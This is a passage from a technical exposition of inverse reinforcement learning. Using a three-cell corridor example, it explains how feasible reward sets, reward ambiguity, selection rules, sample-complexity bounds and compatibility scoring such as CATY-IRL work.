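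Linear constraints have the advantage when the task is to search for unknown rewards rather than test a given one, because a solver can work on all rewards at once. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, classes IRL as inverse optimisation, the problem of finding objectives that would make observed decisions optimal. These linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, but Dong names their size as the main obstacle to scaling. When there are too many constraints to write down, the observer can generate them as needed. The solver proposes a reward, a planning algorithm looks for a policy that beats the observed one under that reward, and each such policy adds a constraint. For continuous states, Parr suggests checking a sample of the constraints and restricting the reward to a weighted sum of chosen features. Describing the whole set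 of feasible rewards is harder still. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, found that no existing algorithm for doing this while collecting data could handle large state spaces.

In large environments the observer often has to use an approximate planner. If the planner finds a better policy than the observed one, the reward doesn't fit, but if it finds none, it may just have searched badly. The Bellman inequalities help because any $v$ that satisfies them gives an upper bound on the suboptimality gap. For the corridor agent that starts in cell 1 with the reward $(0.95, 0, 1)$, setting $v$ to 10 in every cell satisfies all the inequalities and shows that the gap is at most $10 - 9.05 = 0.95$. The policy of staying in cell 1 shows that the gap is at least 0.45. A better planner raises the lower bound and a tighter $v$ reduces the upper bound,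 so the observer can stop once the range is narrow enough to decide whether the reward fits to the accuracy needed.

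## Why do so many rewards pass, and can any policy fail them all?

About a third of all state-only rewards between 0 and 1 make the corridor agent's policy optimal. Some of these rewards differ only in ways that never affect behaviour, such as their units. Others differ in preferences that the agent's behaviour doesn't reveal, such as whether it would rather be stuck in cell 1 or cell 2. If enough rewards pass for these reasons, some reward will fit whatever the agent does, and finding one is then no evidence that the agent is pursuing anything.

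### Changes that leave optimal behaviour alone

Rewards that fit the behaviour without explaining it, as constants do, are *degenerate*.

Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward in every state doesn't either, but only if the agent collects rewards forever, so that every return rises by $c/(1-\gamma)$, or $10c$ in the corridor. Suppose instead that the walk ended when the agent reached cell 3. Under $(0, 0, 1)$ the agent would go straight there. With 1 added to each reward, it could get a return of 10 by never leaving cell 1, compared with $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 \times 2 = 3.52$ for walking to the end.

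*Potential shaping* is a less obvious change. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, known as the potential, and replace the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along a path $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ the added terms contribute

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots$$

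The $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the first bracket cancels with the matching term in the second, the $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$ in the second cancels with the matching term in the third, and so on. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, so shaping changes the return of every path from $s_0$ by the same amount, and the policies keep their ranking. This argument doesn't use the transition probabilities, and Skalse and Abate credit a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell with the proof that shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever those probabilities are. Adding a constant $c$ is the special case in which $\Phi$ equals $-10c$ everywhere.

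Shaping can make a reward unrecognisable. Take $(0, 0, 1)$ in the corridor and use its value function, $(8.1,\ 9,\ 10)$, as the potential. The agent now gets 0 for each step towards cell 3 (for the step from cell 1 to cell 2, $0 + 0.9 \times 9 - 8.1 = 0$) and 0 for staying there. It gets $-0.81$ for staying in cell 1, $-0.9$ for staying in cell 2, $-1.71$ for turning back from cell 2 and $-0.9$ for leaving cell 3. The agent has to look ahead to see the point of leaving cell 1 under the original reward, but with the shaped reward it could act optimally without looking ahead, just by avoiding moves with a negative reward. Cao and colleagues regard this problem of separating immediate rewards from future ones as the fundamental difficulty of IRL.

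An observer who allows only rewards that depend on the current state avoids most of this ambiguity. From cell 2 the agent can reach all three cells, and the added term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(2)$ is the same for all three moves only if $\Phi$ is constant. So in the corridor, shaping can turn one state-only reward into another only by adding a constant.

The observer can then remove the scale and the constant, which no environment could reveal, by setting the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1. The non-constant state-only rewards that fit then form two families, $(0, b, 1)$ for any $b$ from 0 to 1 and $(a, 0, 1)$ for any $a$ up to 0.9. These rewards differ in which of cells 1 and 2 the agent prefers and by how much. The agent never settles in either cell, so watching it walk doesn't show which of these rewards is correct.

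Rewards that depend on the next state can change in one more way without affecting the expected reward. Suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise the agent slips. Raising the reward for slipping by 4 and lowering the reward for success by 1 leaves the expected reward unchanged, since $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8 \times 1$. The reward for a transition that never happens can be anything. Skalse and Abate call these changes *S′-redistribution*.

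### What an observer who saw every optimal action would know

Skalse and Abate describe exactly what remains undetermined if the observer sees *all* the optimal actions in each state, ties included. Let $R_1$ be the agent's reward. Another reward $R_2$ has the same optimal actions if and only if there is a function $\psi$ of the state such that, for every state and action,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\psi(S')\big] \;\leq\; \psi(s),$$

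with equality exactly when $a$ is optimal under $R_1$. Here $S'$ is the random next state, and $\psi$ turns out to be the optimal value function under $R_2$.

This is the earlier formula with penalties, except that the penalty for an unused action must now be positive, because an action missing from the complete list must be worse than those on it. Constant rewards therefore fail unless every action is on the list. In the corridor, if the observer knew that the agent's only tie was between staying in cell 3 and walking into the wall, both constraints would become the strict inequalities $R_2 < R_3$ and $R_1 < 0.1R_2 + 0.9R_3$.

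Observers seldom know whether an agent's behaviour shows all of its optimal actions. An agent with two equally good actions may always take the same one, and an agent with a constant reward, for which every action is optimal, might always move to the right out of habit. Skalse and Abate prove that if the agent may leave out some of its optimal actions, its behaviour does not determine which policies are optimal.

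We can infer little about how the agent ranks the policies it rejects, even from the complete list of optimal actions. The rewards $(0, 0.5, 1)$ and $(0.5, 0, 1)$ have the same optimal actions. For an agent that starts in cell 1, stopping in cell 2 is worth 4.5 under the first reward and 0.5 under the second, while staying in cell 1 is worth 0 under the first and 5 under the second. Skalse and Abate show that such pairs exist in every environment except those with a single state and two actions. Two rewards rank all policies the same way only if they differ by some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

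### With action-dependent rewards, something always fits

Every policy is optimal under a constant reward, so no policy can fail against all rewards. A more useful question is whether a non-degenerate reward fits, ideally one that makes the observed policy better than every other.

If the reward may depend on the action, every deterministic policy has a reward that makes it the only optimal policy. This reward is 1 whenever the agent takes the action the policy prescribes for the current state, and 0 otherwise. Following the policy gives the maximum reward of 1 on every step, and any departure gives 0 on at least one step. This works in every environment, even for a policy that walks into a wall forever. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, accordingly call it "rather trivial" to express a task as a single optimal policy.

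Cao and colleagues mention the same construction and allow any positive reward for the observed actions. But the rewards can't differ too much between states if those actions are to stay optimal. If the corridor agent got 1 for stepping right from cell 1 and 0.01 for its usual actions in the other two cells, continuing its usual actions from cell 2 would be worth 0.1. Going back to cell 1 to collect another reward of 1 would be worth at least 0.9.

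A policy that randomises between actions can never be the only optimal policy for a reward. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate prove that every reward permits certain actions in each state, and that a policy is optimal exactly when it chooses only among those actions, in any proportions. For example, if an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors is optimal, so is always playing rock.

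### A policy that only constant rewards fit

State-only rewards are more restrictive. Suppose the agent swaps between cells 1 and 2, and stays in cell 3 if placed there. By Ng and Russell's theorem, each move must lead to a cell with at least as high a value as the alternatives. The agent steps from cell 1 to cell 2 when it could stay, so $V(2) \geq V(1)$. It steps from cell 2 to cell 1 when it could go to cell 3, so $V(1) \geq V(3)$. It stays in cell 3 when it could go to cell 2, so $V(3) \geq V(2)$. Together these give

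$$V(2) \geq V(1) \geq V(3) \geq V(2),$$

so all three values equal some number $v$. The Bellman equation then gives $R(s) = v - 0.9v = 0.1v$ in every cell. Only constant rewards fit.

This uses the agent's behaviour in cell 3, which an agent that starts in cell 1 never visits. If the observer requires only that the behaviour earn the highest possible return from cell 1, then $(1, 1, 0)$ also fits.

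The corridor has 12 policies if we count actions that lead to the same cell as one. For any policy and any three values $V$, the reward $R = (I - \gamma P_\pi)V$ gives the policy those values. So to find which rewards fit, we only need to check which orderings of the three values the policy allows.

| Rewards that fit the policy | Number of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Some make it better than every other policy | 5 | walk right, stay in cell 3 |
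| Some are not constant, but all leave ties | 4 | step from cell 1 to cell 2, stay in cells 2 and 3 |
| Only constants | 3 | swap between cells 1 and 2, stay in cell 3 |

The example in the middle row requires cells 2 and 3 to have exactly the same reward, since otherwise the agent would leave one for the other. Staying put in all three cells belongs in the bottom row for the same reason.

These rows correspond to three regimes that Komanduru and Honorio (2019) define geometrically in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They treat the coefficients of each constraint as a point in space. A reward fits if all these points lie on one side of the plane through the origin perpendicular to the reward vector, or on the plane itself. The regime depends on where the origin lies relative to the convex hull of the points, the smallest convex shape that contains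 them. If the origin is outside the hull, some reward makes the policy strictly optimal. If it is on the boundary, some rewards fit, but only with ties. If it is inside, Komanduru and Honorio conclude that only the zero reward fits.

As stated, the last case can't occur. The coefficients of every constraint add up to zero, so any non-zero constant reward satisfies them all. The points therefore lie in a hyperplane, and their hull has no interior in the full space. The classification works if we exclude constant rewards and consider the origin's position relative to the hull within that hyperplane. For the swap policy, the origin is then inside the hull, because the differences $V(2)-V(1)$, $V(1)-V(3)$ and $V(3)-V(2)$ add up to zero whatever the rewards are.

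The check can fail if the observer restricts rewards to states and excludes constant rewards. If the observer also rejects rewards that leave ties, the check becomes stricter, and 5 of the 12 policies pass. In a corridor of four cells, 11 of 36 pass. One argument for this stricter version is that a reward drawn at random from a continuous range almost never produces ties. But the goals people describe often do, for example when an agent stands midway between two equally good destinations.

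A failure also has more than one explanation. The agent that stays put everywhere might dislike the effort of moving, which no state-only reward can represent. The agent that swaps between cells 1 and 2 might be a courier carrying parcels from one to the other. If the states also record whether it has a parcel, a reward for deliveries explains everything it does. A failure therefore shows that the observer is wrong about at least one of three things, which are the agent's optimality, the choice of states and the choice of reward class, but it doesn't show which.

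### Sets of policies that no reward singles out

More behaviours fail if the observer knows that the agent finds several policies equally good and all others worse. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* from the perspective of a designer who wants a reward under which exactly the policies they consider acceptable are optimal. They considered Markov rewards, which may depend on the state, the action and the next state but not on earlier history.

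For some sets of acceptable policies, no reward makes exactly those policies optimal. Suppose an agent keeps visiting two states, each with the same two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that use a different action in each state. If both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so the two policies that always repeat one action are also optimal. The instruction "always move in the same direction", with the direction left open, fails on a grid for the same reason. Abel and colleagues also give an example with only one acceptable policy, which differs from an unacceptable one only in a state the agent never reaches. They measure the return from the start, so no reward can separate the two. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) calls the first kind of failure the entailment case and the second the steady-state case.

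Abel and colleagues prove that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a suitable reward exists. Their algorithm calculates the discounted visits of each acceptable policy and of every policy that differs from one of them in a single action. A linear-programming solver then looks for a reward that gives the acceptable policies equal returns and each of these neighbouring policies a lower return. They tested the algorithm on 200 random sets of policies per setting, in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and this was more common when the policies in a set were less alike.

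For some sets of acceptable policies, a reward can separate them from the rest only if they don't all have to be exactly optimal. Suppose there are two states and two actions, and every policy is acceptable except the one that takes the second action in both states. No reward makes exactly those three policies optimal. But if the second action gives slightly less reward than the first in both states, all three do better than the fourth.

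An observer can use these results only if they know that the agent rejects every policy outside the set. Without that knowledge, a constant reward explains any set of policies.

### Why shopping data can fail

Economists have a similar test for consumers, and data can fail it even without such knowledge. The data are a list of purchases and the prices at the time. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the other bundle would have left her with money to spare, she reveals that she likes the first strictly more, assuming that more is better. Under Afriat's theorem (1967), some utility function in which more is better explains the purchases if and only if no chain of revealed preferences that includes a strict one leads from a bundle back to itself. This condition is equivalent to a set of linear inequalities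 having a solution, so a linear-programming solver can run this test too.

Suppose apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and the shopper buys two pears for 4 when two apples would have cost 2. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys two apples for 4 when two pears would have cost 2. The first purchase shows that she strictly prefers two pears to two apples, and the second shows the opposite. No utility function in which more is better can explain both purchases.

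The swap policy also produces a cycle, from cell 2 through cells 1 and 3 and back. But none of the links in the corridor has to be strict, so the cycle only forces the three values to be equal, and constant rewards still pass. In the shop, unspent money and the assumption that more is better together make the links strict. That assumption excludes a shopper who is indifferent to everything.

The menus that budgets create also overlap. The two pears were affordable in both weeks, so the shopper's two choices could conflict. Data from a single week always pass Afriat's test. In an environment, each state is a menu. If rewards depend only on the state, the menus overlap, since the agent can choose to be in cell 2 next from any of the three cells. If rewards may depend on the action, each item is an action in a particular state and appears on only one menu, so no choice can contradict another.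 This is why rewarding the agent for its observed actions always makes them optimal.

Observing the same agent in several environments restores the overlap, provided its reward doesn't change, just as Afriat's test assumes that the shopper's tastes don't change. Abel and colleagues prove that a set of acceptable policies can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

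### Choosing one reward from the set

Most IRL algorithms return a single reward, so they need a rule for choosing among those that fit. Ng and Russell's rule, as Komanduru and Honorio restate it, is to maximise

$$\sum_s \min_{a \neq \pi(s)} \big[(P_\pi - P_a)V\big](s) \;-\; \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|$$

over the rewards that fit, with a cap on the size of each reward. The first sum adds up the margins by which the agent's action beats the next best one in each state. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes rewards to zero unless they add enough to the margins, and the observer sets its weight $\lambda$.

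In the corridor, again counting actions that lead to the same cell as one action, the objective works out as $-R_1 - 1.9R_2 + 2.9R_3 - \lambda(|R_1| + |R_2| + |R_3|)$. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the choice depends on $\lambda$ as follows:

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Chosen reward | Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| between 1 and 1.9 | (0, −1, 1) | (0.5, 0, 1) |
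| between 1.9 and 2.9 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| above 2.9 | (0, 0, 0) | constant |

The behaviour is the same in every row, yet $(0, 0, 1)$ and $(0.5, 0, 1)$ led to different behaviour earlier, when a wall was added between cells 2 and 3. The penalty also depends on how far values are from zero, although adding a constant to a reward doesn't change the behaviour. Komanduru and Honorio's rule, which requires a margin of at least 1 everywhere and then minimises the total size of the rewards, gives $(-0.1, 0, 1)$. This makes cell 2 slightly better than cell 1, so with the wall in place the agent would settle in cell 2.

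Later maximum-margin methods aimed instead to match the demonstrator's performance. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's apprenticeship learning, from 2004, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance to the next car. The algorithm looks for weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, computes an optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats. Once the margin is small, the learner can combine the policies on the list so that its discounted feature totals nearly match the demonstrator's. It then earns nearly the same return as the demonstrator under any weights of bounded size, including the true ones, so it doesn't matter which weights the algorithm ended with as long as the environment stays the same.

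The objection to selection rules is that they add no evidence about the agent's reward. Komanduru and Honorio describe Ng and Russell's criteria as choices made to obtain a unique solution. A large margin isn't evidence that a reward is the true one, since an agent may care only slightly about the difference between its options. The reply is that someone who has to act can't wait for the ambiguity to go away. An engineer who moves a robot to a new building must give it some reward.

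In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli group existing methods by how they treat the unknown reward. Some methods use any reward that fits, without knowing whether it is the right one. Others choose the policy whose greatest possible loss is smallest, which can be overcautious and hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to minimise the average loss over the rewards that fit.

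An average needs weights, and equal weights are not neutral. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a uniform distribution over a cube of rewards can favour some policies over others. In the corridor, a reward drawn at random from the cube has a 33.3% chance of making it optimal to gather in cell 2, and a 31.7% chance each of making it optimal to walk to cell 3 or to cell 1 from everywhere. The chance is only 1.7% each for the policy that goes from cell 2 to cell 3 but stays in cell 1 if placed there, and for its mirror image. The other seven policies have no chance of being optimal. Starting from this distribution therefore means assuming, before seeing anything, that the agent we have been watching is 19 times as likely as the one that stays in cell 1.

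Lazzati and Metelli replace the cube with a region that gives every deterministic policy the same volume, by limiting the values and the losses from deviating instead of the rewards. Because returns are linear in the reward, the policy with the smallest average loss is the one that is optimal for the average reward, which they call the *centroid*. They derive the centroid in closed form for an optimal agent. After rescaling, it assigns 1 to the observed action in each state the agent visits and 0 to every other action there.

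This is the same reward that fits any deterministic policy. If no policy is favoured in advance, averaging over every reward the agent might have cancels out whatever was particular to its goals and leaves a reward for repeating what it did. Lazzati and Metelli saw this in simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, where they reversed the effects of the arrow actions and, in some runs, closed off certain cells. Plans based on the centroid repeated the original actions as far as possible.

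Suppose someone reverses the controls in the corridor, so that "right" now moves the agent left. If the observer has seen the agent in all three cells, taking the old actions still earns the centroid's maximum of 1 per step. The planner therefore chooses "right" in cells 1 and 2 and ends up in cell 1. An agent with the reward $(0, 0, 1)$ would choose "left" and go to cell 3. Replaying the old actions is correct if the agent cared about the actions, but not if it cared about the place, and the observer can't tell which from the agent's behaviour in the original corridor.

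Lazzati and Metelli don't claim that agents' rewards really follow their distribution. They use it only as a mathematical tool for the case where the observer knows nothing else. Often the observer does know more, for example that drivers dislike collisions. This is evidence about a driver's reward that doesn't come from the observed trajectory, so a prior built on it is a justified way to narrow the set.

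## How is the check done with limited data?

The checks so far assume that the observer knows what the agent does in each state and where every action leads. Usually, the observer has only some recorded trajectories and perhaps a chance to try actions in the environment. If the record is missing some of the agent's choices, the check becomes less strict, because it must accept any reward that could explain the missing choices. If the observer is wrong about where actions lead, the check can wrongly accept or wrongly reject a reward.

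### Actions the observer never saw

The observer can find out whether any completion of the record makes the policy optimal without trying each one. It solves the environment for the candidate reward to get the optimal Q-values, then checks that each recorded action has the highest Q-value in its state. If every recorded action passes, choosing a best action in every other state completes an optimal policy. If one fails, no completion is optimal, because every completion includes that suboptimal action. Lazzati and colleagues write the feasible set in this form, with conditions only for the states the agent visits.

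Suppose the observer sees the corridor agent step from cell 1 to cell 2, and then the record ends. The agent may have been heading for cell 2 or for cell 3. Leaving cell 1 is optimal if and only if

$$R_1 \;\leq\; \max\big(R_2,\; 0.1R_2 + 0.9R_3\big).$$

The rewards $(0.9, 1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0, 1)$ both satisfy this condition, but their average, $(0.85, 0.5, 0.5)$, does not, because under the average neither destination is worth leaving cell 1 for. The rewards that fit therefore form a union of cones, one for each completion, instead of a single convex cone. An observer searching for rewards by linear programming may need a separate program for each cone, though testing a single reward still takes only one round of planning. This difficulty does not arise if the record covers every state the agent reaches, since the observer then knows the occupancy measure.

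### Errors in the estimated environment

The coefficients of Ng and Russell's constraints depend on the transition probabilities, which the observer may have to estimate by counting observed transitions. If the estimates are slightly wrong, a reward well inside the cone still passes, but one on the boundary, such as $(0.9, 0, 1)$, may pass or fail depending on the errors.

For some policies, every reward that fits lies on the boundary. An example is the policy that steps from cell 1 to cell 2 and stays put in cells 2 and 3, which requires $R_2 = R_3$. Suppose the observer wrongly estimates that trying to stay in cell 2 lands the agent in cell 1 one time in a hundred. Staying there is then optimal only if $0.99\,V(2) + 0.01\,V(1) \geq V(3)$. The agent's choice in cell 3 requires $V(3) \geq V(2)$, and its choice in cell 1 requires $V(2) \geq V(1)$. All three values must then be equal, so an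 error of one percentage point has ruled out every reward except the constant ones. Komanduru and Honorio conclude that solving such borderline cases would take an infinite number of samples.

If some reward makes the policy strictly optimal, a finite number of samples is enough. Komanduru and Honorio consider rewards whose absolute values sum to 1, and let $\beta$ be a margin by which one of them satisfies every constraint. If each estimated coefficient is within $\beta/2$ of the true one, the reward their method finds also makes the policy optimal in the true environment. The number of samples needed to guarantee this grows with the square of the number of states and with $1/\beta^2$.

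The bound's constants are very large. In the corridor, $\beta$ can be as large as 0.91. If sampling starts in cell 2 and reaches each cell with probability one third, the bound for 95% confidence is about 120 million samples. Someone who knew that moves always have the same result could map the corridor by trying each action once in each cell. The bound also has to hold in much harder environments, so it is more useful for showing how the amount of data needed grows than for deciding how much to collect.

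### Estimating the whole feasible set

Other results are about estimating the whole feasible set. An estimate is accurate if every reward in it is close to some reward in the true set, and vice versa. The amount of data needed for an accurate estimate depends on how the observer can collect it.

Metelli and colleagues gave the first such analysis in 2021. They assumed a *generative model*, a simulator that lets the observer pick any state and action and draw a next state. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumed only a *forward model*, in which the observer starts where episodes start and must take actions to reach the states it wants to sample. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) review this work in *Reward Compatibility* and report that a later paper by Zhao and colleagues found a major problem with its learning framework.

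Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to the generative model. They proved that in the worst case any algorithm needs a number of samples of at least the order of

$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\epsilon^2}\Big(S + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big),$$

and gave an algorithm that matches this rate. Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $\epsilon$ is the permitted error and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of exceeding it. When $S$ is large, doubling the number of states roughly quadruples the data. There are $SA$ state-action pairs to learn about, and each has a probability distribution over $S$ possible next states.

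Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, also studied an observer who has only a fixed batch of data. Their result needs an additional assumption about how well the data cover the environment.

The observer also has to learn the agent's policy. Lazzati and colleagues point out that in the earlier papers, the observer learns a deterministic agent's policy by sampling its action once in each state at each time step. If the agent randomises, the papers assume that each action it uses has at least some minimum probability, because otherwise the observer could miss an action that the agent uses very rarely. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to the inverse of that minimum.

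An accurate estimate of the feasible set doesn't identify the agent's reward. Some of these papers guarantee a result close to any given reward in the set, but Lazzati and colleagues explain that singling out the agent's reward this way would require knowing the agent's value function and the penalties for the actions it doesn't take.

### One unseen action can collapse the set

Sampling every state is impossible when there are millions. Reinforcement learning researchers often deal with this by assuming a *linear* environment, in which $d$ known features describe each state-action pair, and the reward and transition probabilities are both linear in those features. The amount of data needed to find a good policy then depends on $d$ rather than the number of states. Lazzati and colleagues prove that this assumption isn't enough for learning the feasible set.

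The proof uses an environment with $S$ states, any of which can be the starting state. The agent chooses one of two actions and the episode ends. There is a single feature, equal to 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. Every permitted reward function therefore gives $\theta$ for the first action in every state, where $\theta$ is a number between −1 and 1, and 0 for the second.

If the agent takes the first action in every state, every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 fits. If it takes the second action in just one state, that choice requires $\theta \leq 0$ while its choices elsewhere require $\theta \geq 0$, so the feasible set shrinks from an interval to the single point $\theta = 0$.

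An observer who has checked every state but one can't tell these two cases apart. Any set they report must be far from at least one of the two correct answers, so they can't guarantee an accurate estimate without checking the last state. An observer who checks states at random and accepts a small risk of failure can skip a small fraction of them, but the number they have to check still grows in proportion to $S$.

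Linearity doesn't help because it restricts the environment and the reward, but not the agent's policy. Lazzati and colleagues show that the data required no longer depend on the number of states if the observer knows the policy. They also tried two smoothness assumptions. Assuming that similar states have similar features doesn't remove the dependence on the number of states. Assuming that the agent's chosen actions have similar features in similar states does help, but only because the observer can then work out the whole policy from a sample of states.

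The collapse also exaggerates the difference between the two agents. If all starting states are equally likely and $\theta = 1$, the agent with the one exception loses $1/S$ per episode on average. With a million states, the feasible set excludes this reward because of an expected loss of one millionth.

One way to avoid the problem is to look for a single reward that nearly fits. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* does this for continuous states by imposing a random sample of the constraints, and bounds the error from having a finite number of demonstrations. Another way is to take one candidate reward and measure how badly it fits.

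### Scoring a single reward

Lazzati and colleagues use a reward's suboptimality gap instead of testing whether the reward is in the feasible set. The gap is the best achievable return under that reward minus the observed policy's return, and they call it the reward's *(non)compatibility* with the behaviour. The observer chooses a threshold and accepts the reward if its gap is no larger than that. With a threshold of zero, the accepted rewards are the feasible set.

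In their example, a person who can have a muffin, a cake or a soup eats the muffin. One candidate reward gives 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup. Another gives 1 for the cake and 0 for the other two. Neither is in the feasible set, since under both the person should have eaten the cake. But the gap is 0.01 for the first reward and 1 for the second. Swapping the values of the cake and the soup in the first reward leaves the gap at 0.01. This is reasonable, because eating the muffin doesn't reveal which of the other two the person prefers.

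In the corridor, the reward $(0.95, 0, 1)$ has a gap of 0.45 if the agent starts in cell 1 and 0 if it starts in cell 3. If the agent is equally likely to start in any cell, the gap is 0.15.

The gap grows gradually as a reward moves away from the feasible set. With $R_2 = 0$, $R_3 = 1$ and a start in cell 1, the gap is $9R_1 - 8.1$ once $R_1$ exceeds 0.9. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.45 therefore raises the largest acceptable $R_1$ from 0.9 to 0.95.

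### The CATY-IRL algorithm

CATY-IRL, short for "compatibility for IRL", estimates the two returns in the gap from separate data.

In the exploration phase, the algorithm collects data about the environment, in most cases without using a particular reward. It uses an existing method for *reward-free exploration*, which gathers enough data to estimate the best achievable return to within $\epsilon/2$ for any reward it is later given.

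In the classification phase, the algorithm receives a candidate reward, adds it up along each of the agent's recorded trajectories and averages the totals. It then uses the exploration data to estimate the best achievable return, subtracts the agent's average and compares the difference with the threshold. If each of the two estimates is off by at most $\epsilon/2$, the estimated gap is off by at most $\epsilon$.

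The algorithm avoids the earlier negative result because it doesn't need the agent's action in every state. In the example with a million equally likely states, an unseen action in one of them changes the agent's average return by at most one millionth.

For a finite list of $k$ rewards between 0 and 1, the number of agent trajectories that suffices is

$$\frac{2H^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{4k}{\delta}.$$

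With ten-step episodes, a permitted error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the check needs about 88,000 trajectories for one reward and 226,000 for a thousand. The increase is less than threefold because every test reuses the same trajectories.

The algorithm can also cover all bounded rewards at once. The error in the agent's estimated return is linear in the reward, so it is largest at a corner of the cube of permitted rewards, where every entry is as high or as low as possible. This cube has $2^{SAH}$ corners. The bound depends on the logarithm of that number, so the data grow with $SAH$ and not exponentially. Up to logarithmic factors, the bounds for all rewards are:

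| Environment | Trajectories of the agent | Exploration episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Finite, no further structure | $\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$ | $\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\big(S+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\big)$ |
| Linear with $d$ features | $\frac{H^3d}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$ | $\frac{H^5d}{\epsilon^2}\big(d+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\big)$ |

In the first row, the amount of exploration data matches the lower bound for learning the feasible set. Lazzati and colleagues also prove that no algorithm for scoring all rewards can improve on this amount by more than logarithmic factors. So in small environments, scoring every reward needs at least as much exploration data in the worst case as estimating the set. Testing only a few rewards needs less, because the exploration data then grow in proportion to $S$ rather than $S^2$. The main benefit is in large linear environments, where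 the bounds don't depend on $S$. But real environments often aren't linear, and the papers that present CATY-IRL include no experiments.

### Choosing the threshold

The estimated gap can be off by up to $\epsilon$, so a reward whose true gap is close to the threshold may end up on the wrong side. The observer can decide which mistake to avoid by applying a slightly different cutoff to the estimate. Suppose the aim is to accept rewards with a true gap of at most 0.3, and the error is at most 0.1:

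| Cutoff for the estimated gap | Always accepted | Could go either way | Always rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | up to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| 0.3 | up to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | above 0.4 |
| 0.2 | up to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | above 0.3 |

The columns give true gaps, and "always" means whenever the error stays within its limit, which happens with probability at least $1-\delta$. With the lenient cutoff of 0.4, the observer never rejects a reward that should pass but may accept $(0.95, 0, 1)$, whose gap from cell 1 is 0.45. With the strict cutoff of 0.2, the observer never accepts a reward that should fail but may reject one with a gap of 0.15. The lenient cutoff suits someone who wants to rule out rewards without discarding the true one, while the strict cutoff suits someone for whom accepting a poorly fitting reward would be harmful.

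If the goal is to accept only exact fits, a cutoff of $\epsilon$ accepts all of them, but also some rewards with gaps as large as $2\epsilon$. No useful cutoff accepts only exact fits, because noisy data can't distinguish a gap of zero from a very small one. Under these guarantees, a finite sample can show that a reward doesn't fit, but not that it fits exactly.

A threshold above zero also leaves room for an agent that makes small mistakes.

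### The gap depends on the scale of the reward

Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change its gap, but multiplying the reward by a positive number multiplies the gap by the same number. Any reward would therefore pass if we scaled it down enough. For example, with a threshold of 0.1 and a start in cell 1, $(0.95, 0, 1)$ fails with a gap of 0.45, while $(0.095, 0, 0.1)$ passes with a gap of 0.045, even though the two rewards represent the same preferences.

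The threshold therefore means little until the observer fixes a scale, such as the range from 0 to 1 used earlier. Fixing the scale also helps detect rewards that pass the check because they are nearly constant. The reward $(1, 0.99, 0.99)$ has a gap of only 0.09 from cell 1, although an agent with this reward would never leave that cell. Rescaling the reward to span the range from 0 to 1 gives $(1, 0, 0)$, which has a gap of 9.

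Lazzati and colleagues respond to the objection that equivalent rewards shouldn't get different scores. If the agent really receives something measurable, such as money, the reward's scale is meaningful. If the reward only represents preferences, its scale is arbitrary, and gaps can be compared only between rewards on the same scale.

They also consider dividing the agent's return by the best achievable return. This ratio doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, but it changes when we add a constant to them. For $(0.95, 0, 1)$ it is $9.05/9.5$, or about 95%, and adding 1 to every reward raises it to $19.05/19.5$, or about 98%. They show that no useful function of these two returns is independent of both the scale and the constant. Rescaling and shifting can turn any pair of unequal returns into any other pair in the same order, so the value of such a function could depend only on which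 return is larger.

The observer can avoid this problem by dividing the gap by the difference between the best and worst achievable returns, which cancels both the scale and the constant. For $(0.95, 0, 1)$ from cell 1, the worst policy steps to cell 2 and stays there, which returns 0.95. The normalised gap is $0.45/(9.5 - 0.95)$, or about 5%. For a constant reward, the normalised gap is zero divided by zero, which the observer can treat as a sign that the reward is degenerate.

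### When the observer can't explore

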